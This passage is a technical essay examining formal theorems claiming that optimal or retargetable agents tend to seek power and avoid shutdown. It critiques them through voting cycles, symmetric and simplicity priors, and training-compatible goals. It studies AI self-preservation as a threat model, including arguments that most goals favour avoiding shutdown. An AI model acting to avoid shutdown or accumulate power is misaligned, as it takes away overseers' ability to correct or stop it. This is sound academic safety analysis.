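Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to single states in which an agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for any one of them, most priors make the agent's best long-run pattern at least as likely to lie elsewhere as there. If it can reach three or more, the reverse does not hold. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that would do best elsewhere must avoid shutdown altogether. It can still pass through states that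 it is able to leave. For example, a robot that tends not to idle forever in the centre of a room may still cross the centre.

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score. They imagine a player who will die at once if he goes left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going in other directions. They conclude that optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the goals this conclusion covers look nothing like Pac-Man's score.

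This conclusion is narrower than a general tendency to stay alive. In the paper's version, the "game over" state displays the final configuration of the maze, so deaths in different configurations count as different end states. The agent avoids an immediate death partly because surviving keeps many later deaths available.

The results about POWER and the results about optimal choice can also disagree. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, with independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The results agree when each action leads to long-run patterns that the other rules out, and one action's set of patterns contains a copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably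 common where actions are irreversible.

Because POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues had no matching result for the probability that an action is optimal.

### How large is the majority?

The pairing proof guarantees only that the larger position doesn't lose. In the three-outcome example, however, Y wins by two to one in every orbit without ties, because each goal that favours X has two partners that favour Y. One comes from swapping the values of a and b, and the other from swapping the values of a and c. If the values of a, b and c are (3, 2, 1), the partners are (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). If the values are (3, 1, 2), the partners are (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). These four partners are all different, and they are the only arrangements in which Y wins.

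Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalise this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They define one set of options as containing n copies of another if n exchanges each carry the smaller set into the larger one, and no exchange disturbs the copies made by the others. When the exchanges also leave the full menu of options unchanged, each orbit has at least n times as many goals that favour the larger set as goals that favour the smaller, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in every orbit rank the larger set at least as high as the smaller. They also prove a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, in this sense of copies, then at least 500 times as many goals favour going right as favour going left.

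Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes. Going left leads to the ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. With values of 10, 5 and 0, this is the same as our earlier three-outcome example, and surviving is the best choice in two thirds of the orbit.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets, gives a case with three copies. Suppose the agent's goal assigns a weight to each kind of item and depends on which items the agent holds at the end of a long run. If the agent stays in the first room, it can end with a key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can end with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three weights in turn gives three copies, so at least three quarters of the arrangements of any four weights make leaving at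 least as likely as staying.

### Agents that don't choose the best option

So far the agent has always picked the best option for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli show that the pairing argument requires only that we can redirect the agent by rearranging its goal. If the agent heads for the smaller set under one goal, exchanging the values must make it head for the larger set. They call a decision rule with this property *retargetable*.

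The table applies several decision rules to the three-outcome example. The agent now chooses among all three outcomes, and an arrangement counts for Y if the agent is more likely to end up with b or c than with a.

| How the agent chooses | Arrangements for Y | Arrangements for X | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, with chances proportional to e raised to the outcome's value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
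| At random among outcomes worth at least 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The fourth rule is *satisficing*, which means accepting anything good enough. When a is worth only 1, the agent rules it out and always chooses b or c. Otherwise a and one of the other outcomes are both good enough, and the agent picks between them with equal probability. Y therefore gets two votes and X gets none, so the two-to-one majority holds, but the agent is more likely to choose Y in only a third of the arrangements. The rest are ties. Turner and Tadepalli's figures for a satisficer playing Pac-Man show the same pattern, although their caption describes two thirds of the arrangements as strictly favouring survival. The general theorem still holds because ties don't count, but it would be an overstatement to say that most satisficers favour the larger set.

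More generally, the result holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. It fails for an agent that always picks a, because changing the goal doesn't change its choice. It can also fail when an agent's ability is limited. DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no set of item weights could redirect it to the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will tend to be more retargetable, because they can reach more outcomes.

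The result also depends on what we rearrange. Montezuma's Revenge starts with five available actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every action but down leads to death. If goals attach rewards to the first action, there are four alternatives to going down, and at least four times as many rearranged goals favour one of them as favour down. If goals attach rewards to where the agent ends up, most of them favour staying alive, and so going down. Turner and Tadepalli consider redirecting the agent through rewards on its first action less worrying, and less useful in practice.

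Turner has since become much more sceptical about applying these results to trained systems. In a May 2023 note on his post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reasons are that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward's usual role in training is to supply the signal that updates a network. These objections apply to using the theorems to make predictions about trained systems, but not to using orbit majority to compare what an agent with a given goal could achieve from different positions.

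### For certain outcomes, the majority is a count of options

The comparison is simple when each position lets the agent secure some list of outcomes with certainty. Suppose p outcomes are available only from the first position, q only from the second, and r from both.

If p is at least q, we can pair each of the q outcomes with a different one of the p outcomes, swap the values within each pair, and leave the rest alone. The first position then contains a copy of the second, so it never loses the count. If p is greater than q, the first position wins by p votes to q in the orbit of goals that value a single outcome. If p equals q, each position contains a copy of the other, and they tie in every orbit. Since both positions share the same r outcomes, p is greater than q exactly when the first position offers more outcomes. So when outcomes are certain, orbit majority ranks positions by the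 number of outcomes they offer.

We can also calculate the size of the majority when a goal values every outcome differently. Across the goal's orbit, each of the p + q + r outcomes is the best of them equally often, so the first position wins in p/(p + q + r) of the arrangements, the second wins in q/(p + q + r), and the rest are ties. For example, if the first position secures nine outcomes and the second secures only one other, the first wins in 90% of the arrangements.

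This makes every pair of such positions that inclusion left incomparable comparable, with some pairs tied. A bunch of keys for the front door and shed now ties with a bunch for the front door and garage. Adding an attic key to the first bunch ranks it higher, whereas under inclusion the two bunches would still be incomparable. But the ranking depends on how we divide up the outcomes, the same problem that Thorstad's Dreamland raises for POWER.

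The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu reached the same counting rule in 1990 without considering goals. They wanted to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, and they assumed that the ranking is transitive and meets three conditions. First, any two sets with a single option rank equally. Second, a set of two options ranks above a set with only one of them. Third, adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged. Counting follows from these assumptions, as the example of the keys shows. The shed key alone ranks equally with the garage key alone, and the shed and attic keys together rank above the shed key alone, so they also rank above the garage key. Adding the front door key to both sets leaves the set of three keys above the set of two.

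## Do majority verdicts add up to an ordering?

Orbit majority compares positions two at a time, by counting rearranged goals or priors. Its verdicts are not always *transitive*, meaning that A can rank at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without A ranking at least as high as C. They therefore can't always put a longer list in order.

Turner and colleagues give a milder warning in a footnote. In the two-room environment, the dead end has no more POWER than the lower left state under most priors, and the lower left state has no more than the lower right under most priors. It doesn't follow that all three are in that order under most priors, because the two majorities need not contain the same priors.

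Each pairwise verdict can hold in most cases while the full ordering they imply holds in only a minority. Suppose an agent values six outcomes differently. One position secures a single outcome, a second secures two others, and a third secures the remaining three. Across all arrangements of the six values, the second position beats the first in 2/3 of cases, the third beats the second in 3/5, and the third beats the first in 3/4. The majorities therefore rank the third position first, the second next, and the first last. But the third has the best of the six outcomes in only 1/2 of the arrangements, and the second beats the first in 2/3 of those, so the full ordering holds in only 1/3 of all arrangements.

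This is a problem only for claims about all three positions at once. When each position secures its outcomes with certainty, the pairwise verdicts still form an ordering, because orbit majority compares the number of outcomes and such comparisons are transitive. When outcomes are uncertain, the verdicts may not form an ordering.

### Three committees in a circle

Suppose three hiring committees each choose between Ann, Ben and Cal by a fixed lottery that the agent can't influence:

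| Committee | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| M | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| K | 20% | 20% | 60% |

L and M differ only in how they divide 80% between Ann and Ben, so the agent prefers L exactly when it values Ann above Ben. Swapping those two values turns every goal that favours L into one that favours M, so L and M tie in every orbit. M and K also tie in every orbit, because they differ only in how they divide 80% between Ben and Cal.

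If orbit majority were transitive, L would tie with K. L is better than K exactly when Cal is worth less to the agent than the average of Ann and Ben. If the agent wants one candidate and is indifferent between the other two, K is better only when the favourite is Cal, so L wins by two to one. If the agent wants to keep one candidate out and is equally happy with either of the others, L is better only when the unwanted candidate is Cal, so L loses by two to one. The verdict depends on the orbit, so orbit majority ranks L and K in neither direction.

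The failure isn't peculiar to ties. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of choosing the new employee itself on committee L, a 1% chance on M, and still no influence on K. Now L outranks M. Swapping the values of Ann and Ben reverses the original difference between the two lotteries, while the extra influence helps L under both arrangements, so whenever one arrangement favours M, its partner favours L by more. M outranks K for the same reason, this time with Ben and Cal swapped. Yet L still doesn't outrank K. The table gives the attainable value of each committee for an agent that wants to keep one candidate out:

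| Unwanted candidate | L | M | K | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.400 | L, M, K |
| Ben | 0.608 | 0.406 | 0.800 | K, L, M |
| Ann | 0.608 | 0.802 | 0.800 | M, K, L |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.670 | 0.667 | L, M, K |

L beats M in two of the three cases, M beats K in two, and K beats L in two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785. Majorities can contradict one another even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as "voting" on which position has more POWER, and their method has the same problem.

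The circle doesn't extend to every orbit. When the agent has a single favourite, L beats K by two to one. K could never win in all orbits anyway, because L has a higher average than K under every prior that stays the same when we rearrange it (except one certain that the agent is indifferent). So orbit majority never ranks K above L, but it gives no verdict where transitivity requires one.

We could fill such gaps by ranking L at least as high as K whenever a chain of verdicts connects them. But we can turn any fixed lottery into any other by moving probability between two outcomes at a time, and each step is a tie, so all positions in which the agent has no influence would tie. This is attractive as a judgement about power, since an agent with no influence over an appointment has no more power on one committee than on another. It would be a poor basis for predicting the agent's choices,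 though. An observer who knows only that the agent wants to keep one of the three out, with each equally likely to be the unwanted one, should expect it to choose the original K over the original L two times in three.

### Relabelling whole feasible sets

Tarsney compares feasible sets directly instead of counting goals. He argues that if we want to predict an agent without knowing its goals, its power shouldn't depend on *which* outcomes it can bring about. Two positions should therefore have equal power if relabelling the outcomes turns one feasible set into the other. Under *permuted inclusion*, one position ranks at least as high as another if some relabelling turns the second position's feasible set into a subset of the first's. It ranks strictly higher if, under some relabelling, the first set contains everything in the second and other lotteries as well.

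This relation is transitive because relabellings can be applied in turn. If one fits C's feasible set inside B's, and another fits B's inside A's, together they fit C's inside A's. Among the original three committees, permuted inclusion ranks M equal to K, since each assigns 60%, 20% and 20% in some order. It doesn't rank L against either of them, because no relabelling turns 40%, 40% and 20% into those figures, so the chain of comparisons that made orbit majority intransitive doesn't arise.

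Tarsney's Proposition 3 says that his random agent is at least as likely to choose the position that ranks higher by permuted inclusion. Unlike his first two propositions, this one relies on his condition that every rearrangement of a goal is equally likely. The proposition also says that a strictly higher rank may bring no advantage. In his example, which we can restate with our candidates, the first position offers one lottery and the second offers a choice of two, or any mixture of them:

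| Lottery | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second position, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second position, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping Ann and Ben turns the first position's lottery into option 1. The second position has both option 1 and option 2, so it ranks strictly higher. But an agent that prefers Ann to Ben chooses the first position, an agent that prefers Ben chooses the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. Option 2 helps only agents that would have chosen the second position even without it.

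To guarantee an advantage, Tarsney strengthens the relation to *permuted interiority*, which requires a relabelled copy of the smaller set to fit inside the larger set with room to spare in every direction. By Proposition 4, a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, though not certain to. The proof uses goals for which the smaller set and its copy are equally good. Under these goals, the agent can do strictly better from the larger set because there is room around the copy. The same holds for nearby goals that slightly favour the smaller set over its copy, and these goals make the larger set the more likely choice. In the example above, the borderline goals are those that value Ann and Ben equally. The second position offers no improvement under these goals, because both of its options leave Cal's chance at 1/6.

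### Swaps work and rotations don't

Both propositions depend on a step that isn't always valid. Tarsney says that a random agent is exactly as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as to prefer the copy to the original. This is true if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can fail if the relabelling moves three outcomes around in a circle. Consider three more committees with fixed lotteries:

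| Committee | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| E | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| F | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Moving each candidate's chance one place to the right, with Cal's chance going to Ann, turns D into E, E into F, and F back into D. Permuted inclusion therefore ranks all three equal, and by Proposition 3 a random agent should be equally likely to choose D or E. But an agent with a single favourite prefers D if the favourite is Ann and E if it is Ben or Cal, so E wins by two to one. Tarsney's conditions don't rule this out. A prior can treat all three candidates alike and give every region of goals some probability while putting 99% of its weight very close to the three single-favourite goals. An agent drawn from that prior chooses E about two times in three.

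The symmetry of the prior guarantees only that E beats D as often as F beats E, and as often as D beats F. Each of these can have probability two thirds, which gives another Condorcet cycle. If the relabelling were a swap, applying it twice would restore the original labels, so F would be the same committee as D, and E would beat D as often as D beats E.

Proposition 4 has the same gap because its proof relies on Proposition 3. If we give the agent on committee D a 1% chance of choosing the new employee, D outranks E by permuted interiority. But E still wins by two to one, because an agent that wants only Ben gets him with probability 0.307 on D and 0.5 on E, and one that wants only Cal gets him with probability 0.208 on D and 0.3 on E.

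Turner and colleagues avoid this error by accepting only relabellings that undo themselves. Tarsney's two arguments also work under that restriction. But the resulting comparison isn't transitive, because one swap followed by another may be a rotation, which doesn't undo itself. Swapping Ann and Ben in committee D gives 30%, 50% and 20%, and then swapping Ann and Cal gives committee E. Each swap produces a tie in every orbit, but the only relabelling that turns D into E is the rotation. Orbit majority doesn't rank D and E, since D wins by two to one when the agent wants to keep one candidate out.

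So allowing all relabellings gives a transitive relation that sometimes predicts the wrong choice, while allowing only swaps gives reliable majorities that aren't transitive. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement to any rearrangement that turns every goal favouring the smaller set into one favouring the larger, even if applying it twice doesn't restore the original goal. This can establish more majorities, but it doesn't make them transitive. The swaps that link L to M and M to K already meet the relaxed condition, and there is still no verdict between L and K.

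How much the restriction excludes depends on the positions. Of the six ways to relabel three outcomes, four undo themselves when applied twice, including the one that changes nothing. With ten outcomes, only 9,496 of the 3,628,800 relabellings do (about 0.26%). If the feasible sets have no symmetry, the one relabelling that fits is unlikely to be among them. But many examples have symmetry. If a position secures certain outcomes and nothing else, it doesn't matter which outcome replaces which, so we can always find a suitable swap. The strong and weak committees treat all candidates alike, so no relabelling changes their feasible sets.

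Permuted inclusion does let us compare averages reliably, whichever relabelling we use. Relabelling a feasible set changes which arrangement of a goal suits it best, but not its average attainable value over all the arrangements. So if one position contains a relabelled copy of another, it has at least as high an average in every orbit. Committees D, E and F each give the agent's single favourite an average chance of 1/3, although each loses a majority vote to another. In Tarsney's two-option example, the second position has the higher average even though agents choose the two positions equally often. It is better by a third of the difference in value between Ben and Ann when the agent prefers Ben, and worse by only a sixth of that difference when the agent prefers Ann.

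### Better on average, or better for more goals?

Averages and counts can also rank options in opposite orders. In the detour example from Turner and colleagues, moving north leads to higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but moving north-east is optimal twice as often.

A simple layout produces these figures. A lodge lies to the north, and the agent can stay there forever or walk on to a gate. The gate lies to the north-east and leads to two end states, and the agent must enter one of them and stay there. From the lodge, the agent can settle in any of three places, and the best of three uniform draws averages 3/4. From the gate, it can settle in only two, and the best of two averages 2/3.

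The lodge is the best of the three places with probability 1/3, and the agent gains by going north only in that case. Otherwise the best place is beyond the gate, and stopping at the lodge makes the agent arrive one step later. A delay of one step doesn't affect an average over an endless future, so it doesn't reduce the lodge's POWER at γ = 1. But Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as those that remain optimal when γ is just below 1, so a one-step delay is enough to determine which route is optimal.

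The two methods disagree because the lodge offers a large gain for a third of goals and a tiny loss for the rest. When the lodge is best, it beats the better end state by 1/4 on average, and the agent gains this difference at every step forever. When an end state is best, the agent loses about 3/8 on average by taking the detour, but only once. Counting goals ranks the gate higher, while averaging ranks the lodge higher by 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a median and a mean.

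An action can lead to more POWER than another under a given prior and still be less likely to be optimal under that prior (Proposition B.1). Proposition B.4 extends this to majorities of priors. From the lodge, the agent can settle everywhere it could settle from the gate, so the lodge has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most priors. If moving north were also at least as likely to be optimal for most priors, this would have to hold under the independent uniform prior, which is the only member of its orbit. But under that prior, moving north is optimal with probability 1/3 and the alternative with probability 2/3. An observer who knows that one position has more POWER for most priors therefore can't infer that most agents will move to it.

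## Does counting rearrangements assume a prior over goals?

Orbit majority counts each rearrangement of a goal once, which requires no probabilities. In the three-outcome example, where X secures a and Y secures b or c, four of the six arrangements favour Y, whatever the agent wants. But a ranking by power should also help us understand agents, or what positions are worth to them. To use the count this way, we need a reason to weight the six arrangements equally, and equal weights look a lot like a prior.

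### The symmetry behind the count

A prior is *permutation-invariant* if every rearrangement of a goal is as likely as the goal itself. For single goals, orbit majority has an exact translation into such priors. One position ranks at least as high as another if and only if, under every permutation-invariant prior, the first is at least as likely to be the better position as the second. (Ties count for neither.)

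One direction of the proof uses a prior that spreads probability equally over the goals in a single orbit and gives none to any other goal. This prior is permutation-invariant, and under it the probability that a position is better equals the fraction of the orbit's goals for which it is better. A ranking that holds under every permutation-invariant prior must therefore hold in every orbit.

In the other direction, if we draw a goal from any permutation-invariant prior and shuffle its values at random, the shuffled goal has the same distribution as the original, because the prior treats all arrangements alike. Given the original goal, the shuffled one is equally likely to be any member of its orbit, so a position that never loses the vote is at least as likely to be better as worse. This holds for every orbit, so it holds for the prior as a whole.

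Every permutation-invariant prior thus gives equal weight to all the goals within an orbit, though it can make one orbit far more likely than another without affecting the verdict. Independent uniform rewards qualify, as does certainty that the agent has a single favourite outcome, with no idea which. A one-in-six suspicion that the agent wants only the dead end does not qualify. Neither does a belief that the agent always values the two states of the right room equally, since this singles out a pair of states.

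Tarsney calls these priors "symmetric" and defends them by arguing that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no grounds for treating one outcome differently from another.

So the method doesn't need a particular prior, but it does need some symmetry in the prior, and for many pairs a little is enough. When one feasible set contains a copy of another, the pairing proof uses only one exchange of states, so the larger set is at least as likely to be better under any prior that the exchange leaves unchanged. For example, to rank the lower right state above the lower left, an observer only has to treat the two rooms alike. The observer can hold any opinion about the dead end, and can even believe that the two states within each room are always equally valuable.

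Turner and colleagues' definition is more demanding, because it counts over priors as well as single goals. A permutation-invariant prior is the only member of its orbit, so the higher-ranked position must also have at least as high an average under every such prior. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only candidates for a job. On one committee the agent can set Ann's chance anywhere from 50% to 60%, and on another anywhere from 40% to 55%. An agent that wants Ann does better on the first committee (60% against 55%), and an agent that wants Ben does better on the second (60% against 50%). The committees tie if we count single goals, but the second ranks higher if we count priors, because an agent equally likely to want either candidate gets its favourite 57.5% of the time there and 55% on the first.

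### The footnote about voting

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition that the word "most" and the comparison with voting give each member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their closing discussion, they argue that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to reward power-seeking whenever the conditions of their theorems hold. They add that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid encouraging harmful power-seeking.

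That last claim may well be right, but it is a conjecture about design and doesn't follow from the theorems. The theorems establish how many arrangements favour each position, but they don't model how a designer chooses among them.

Turner and colleagues also point out that their results apply even to an observer who knows the agent's reward function. This doesn't remove the need for symmetry, because the real observer has no reason to change any prediction to match what most imaginary observers, each certain of a different reward function, would predict.

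### How much bias can a majority survive?

Equal weights are an idealisation, so we should ask how unequal they can be before the result changes. Suppose that no goal in an orbit is more than k times as likely as any other, and that at least n times as many goals favour the larger position as favour the smaller. Let m be the number of goals that favour the smaller position, and let w be the probability of the least likely goal. The goals that favour the larger position then have a total probability of at least nmw, and those that favour the smaller have at most kmw. So if n is at least k, the goals that favour the larger position are together at least as probable as those that favour the smaller.

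In the three-outcome example, n is 2. If each goal that rates a highest is twice as likely as each of the others, X and Y are equally likely to be the better position. If each is three times as likely, the two arrangements that favour X have a total weight of 6 and the four that favour Y have a total weight of 4, so X is the better position with probability 60%.

The larger the majority of rearrangements that favours a position, the more bias it takes to reverse the ranking. Suppose each agent has a single favourite outcome, and one position secures nine outcomes while another secures only one other outcome. The ranking can reverse only if an observer thinks that one outcome is more than nine times as likely to be the favourite as at least one of the nine. If one position secures ten outcomes and the other secures nine different ones, the ranking reverses if the observer thinks each of the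 nine is 12% more likely to be the favourite than each of the ten.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the bias works against the larger position. If the agent's favourite is a with probability 40%, b with probability 1% and c with probability 59%, then k is 59, far above n, but Y is still better 60% of the time. The verdict holds as long as the n partners of each goal that favours the smaller position are together at least as likely as that goal. So to overturn a majority, we have to show that real goals are concentrated on the ones the smaller position serves best, not just that they are far from random.

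### Goals that somebody chose

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to what he calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, and show only that rearranging any desirable reward function can produce many undesirable ones. But we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. He says the most we learn from the theorems is that designers should use some judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but insists that this "must be argued for, not assumed", which is a fair reply to the conjecture by Turner and colleagues.

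Thorstad also cites Gallow's work as a sign of how little we can derive without assumptions about designers. Without those assumptions, agents tend to preserve their options and current goals and to leave less to chance. Thorstad doubts that these tendencies amount to seeking power over people.

Thorstad also objects in the same paper that the theorems describe agents without much moral understanding or motivation. He notes that AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. If more capable systems also act on such judgements, goals that favour harming people will be much rarer than their rearrangements. In his later paper, he reports asking GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused. One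 model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act, but it is the right kind of evidence because it bears on which goals agents actually have.

Thorstad makes the objection most sharply with an example about himself. When an old lady wants to cross the road, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out a robber. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three quarters of the arrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He makes the same point about an agent whose values favour shutdown. Most rearrangements of those values favour staying on, but this shows that the agent was lucky to have its values only if it could easily have had the others. We can't determine that from a model with no account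 of learning or training.

In the example with four actions, the bound has n = 3, and k is surely in the thousands for anyone with a decent upbringing. Each additional crime raises n by one but adds almost nothing to the probability of crime, so the count fails as a guide to behaviour here.

The counting argument may still hold in some cases where upbringing or design has shaped an agent's goals. Thorstad's decent values are concentrated on a small share of the options available to him on the street, but many other decent goals need resources. Someone who wants to vaccinate a district has goals that are just as far from random, and is still better off with a larger budget. For shutdown, Thorstad's argument requires training to produce goals under which shutdown is the best available option. He thinks that even an imperfect moral learner would prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity. It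 is plausible that such an agent would choose shutdown if those were the only alternatives, but less plausible if it could also stay on and do something useful.

A second reply is to use the comparison only to describe what a position makes possible. A kind person alone with a frail one has the power to rob her, and we want a measure of power to reflect this however unlikely the robbery is. For this purpose, we can give equal votes because we have decided to ignore which outcomes the agent wants, without believing that all goals are equally likely. This protects the comparison from Thorstad's objection, but we can then no longer use it to predict what the agent will do.

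### Rewards for features

Designers almost always reward features of states, such as points scored or dots eaten, rather than choosing a separate reward for each state. If we shuffle the rewards in Pac-Man among all the possible screens, one screen might get a large reward and a nearly identical one nothing. Almost every rearrangement of a sensible reward function is one that nobody would write down.

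We can instead hold the features fixed and rearrange the weights that a goal attaches to them. This sometimes strengthens a majority and sometimes reverses it. Suppose an agent reaches a fork with two places to settle on the left and three on the right. If we count places, right wins three to two. Now suppose all three places on the right contain coal, while one on the left contains iron and the other gold. If the agent's goal depends only on which resource it ends up with, we count resources rather than places, and left wins two to one.

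Counting over features can also leave a pair of options unranked. Suppose the left path ends in an empty room and the right path ends in a choice between a room with coal and a room with iron. If we count over rooms, right wins two to one. But if the agent's goal gives both resources negative weights, swapping the weights leaves both negative, and the agent prefers the empty room either way. If both weights are positive, it always goes right. To get a majority for going right in every orbit, we have to assume that the agent wants at least one of the resources, which symmetry alone doesn't imply.

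Turner and Tadepalli build restrictions of this kind into their theorem. We can start from a limited set of goals, such as those a designer might plausibly specify, and count only the rearrangements that belong to it. The exchanges in the proof must then turn each goal in the set that favours the smaller option into another goal in the set, which is a weaker requirement than full symmetry. Whether this requirement is met depends on which goals we consider plausible, so we have to describe them before we start counting.

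### Are simple goals more likely?

Another option is a *simplicity prior*, which might give a goal whose shortest description takes L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rearranging a simple goal, such as "one point per dot", usually produces a complicated one, such as a long list of unrelated numbers. The ratio k within an orbit can therefore be extremely large.

During an online discussion of the theorems, one defender offered a proof that majorities would still hold if goals were weighted by simplicity. Suppose N different exchanges each turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours survival. We can describe each new goal as the old one plus an exchange, which should add only a small, fixed number of bits. The N survival goals would then be nearly as simple as the shutdown goal, and together they would far outweigh it.

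A critic replied that the description must also state which of the N exchanges to apply, which takes log₂ N bits. With 1,024 exchanges, those 10 extra bits reduce each new goal's weight to 1/1,024 of what it would otherwise be. All 1,024 goals together then have only as much weight as one would have had without the extra bits, which exactly cancels the advantage in numbers. The defender accepted this and made a weaker claim, that survival goals would at worst be slightly less likely than shutdown goals.

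The critic then questioned the small, fixed number of bits. A description that finds the exchanges that work needs a model of the environment and a procedure for checking each exchange against it. If these take 100 bits, the argument shows only that the survival goals have at least 2^−100 of the shutdown goal's weight, a negligible lower bound. The defender withdrew the argument but still thought similar results were likely to hold in practice.

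The critic refuted the proof, but its conclusion may still hold, since many survival goals may have shorter descriptions of their own. "Collect as many coins as possible" is short, and hard to achieve after shutdown. But the size of the majority is no longer very informative. If we write descriptions so that none is the beginning of another, their weights add up to at most 1. A shutdown goal with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, so all the other goals in its orbit can outweigh it by at most 1,023 to one, even if 10^100 of them favour survival. The result depends on whether the few simplest goals favour survival or shutdown.

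The length of a description also depends on the language. Shutdown goals are simpler in a language that has a single word for shutdown than in one where shutdown takes several words to describe, and the difference can be enough to reverse a ranking. We could pick a language and calculate POWER under the resulting prior, but we would then be choosing a single prior.

### What training leaves open

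Training also narrows the goals an agent might have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study whether a majority remains among the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They call these goals the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was best in each state it visited.

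Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down. They assume that the agent can't get back from there to any state it visited in training, and that no reward is negative. They argue that training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so swapping those rewards turns one training-compatible goal into another. If the agent's goal favours shutdown, we can swap the shutdown reward with the reward of a state the agent can visit repeatedly. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once,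 so the new goal makes it avoid shutdown if the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than one.

If n states meet this condition, Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. States that the agent can stay in once it arrives meet the condition easily. At γ = 0.9, every such state within 22 steps qualifies, and at γ = 0.99, every one within 459 steps does. With nine qualifying states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least 90% of those goals, ignoring ties.

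Shutdown gives its reward only once, while the dead end in the two-room environment gives its reward at every step. This difference matters because if shutdown also gave its reward at every step, a resting place two steps away might not qualify. The agent could lose more by taking the extra step than it gained from a slightly higher reward.

The result also assumes that the agent couldn't reach the new states during training, as with a new level of a game. Suppose the agent could have opened a door in training but never did. A goal with a huge reward behind the door doesn't fit that behaviour, so we can't freely swap the reward behind the door with others.

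Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which is one of the simplifications they would like later work to relax. This still assumes symmetry, but only over the states that the agent never visited. Whether that is reasonable depends on how agents generalise, and CoinRun is a difficult case for this assumption. If the rewards of new states were independent of what the agent had learned, it would be no more likely to run to the end of a changed level than anywhere else. But it ran to the end because it carried over a feature from training. To predict what such an agent will do about shutdown, we would need to know which features it has learned and how shutdown scores on them.

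### One outcome or three?

All these objections concern how we weight a list of goals, but the list itself depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose outcome a can happen on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and an agent at X can choose the day. If we count each day as a separate outcome, X secures three outcomes and Y still secures two, so Y's majority of two to one becomes a majority of three to two for X, though neither position has changed. If the day is instead left to chance, with each equally likely, we get no verdict, because the result depends on the kind of goal. X wins by three to two when the agent has a single favourite among the five outcomes, but Y wins by three to nothing, with two ties, when the agent wants to avoid one outcome and likes the rest equally.

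This is a problem for the appeal to ignorance, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no more reason to use one list of outcomes than the other. Symmetry over the original three outcomes gives a one-in-three chance that a is the agent's favourite, while symmetry over the five gives a three-in-five chance that some version of a is.

Majorities can disappear if we divide outcomes finely enough. This happens in a deterministic world where each outcome includes a complete record of the buttons the agent pressed, even those pressed after shutdown, when they no longer do anything. Every first press then leads to the same number of possible records. We can exchange the records that begin with one button for those that begin with another, so all first presses, including the one that shuts the agent down, tie in every orbit. The old majorities return if agents don't care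 about the record, but then their goals are no longer symmetric over these finer outcomes.

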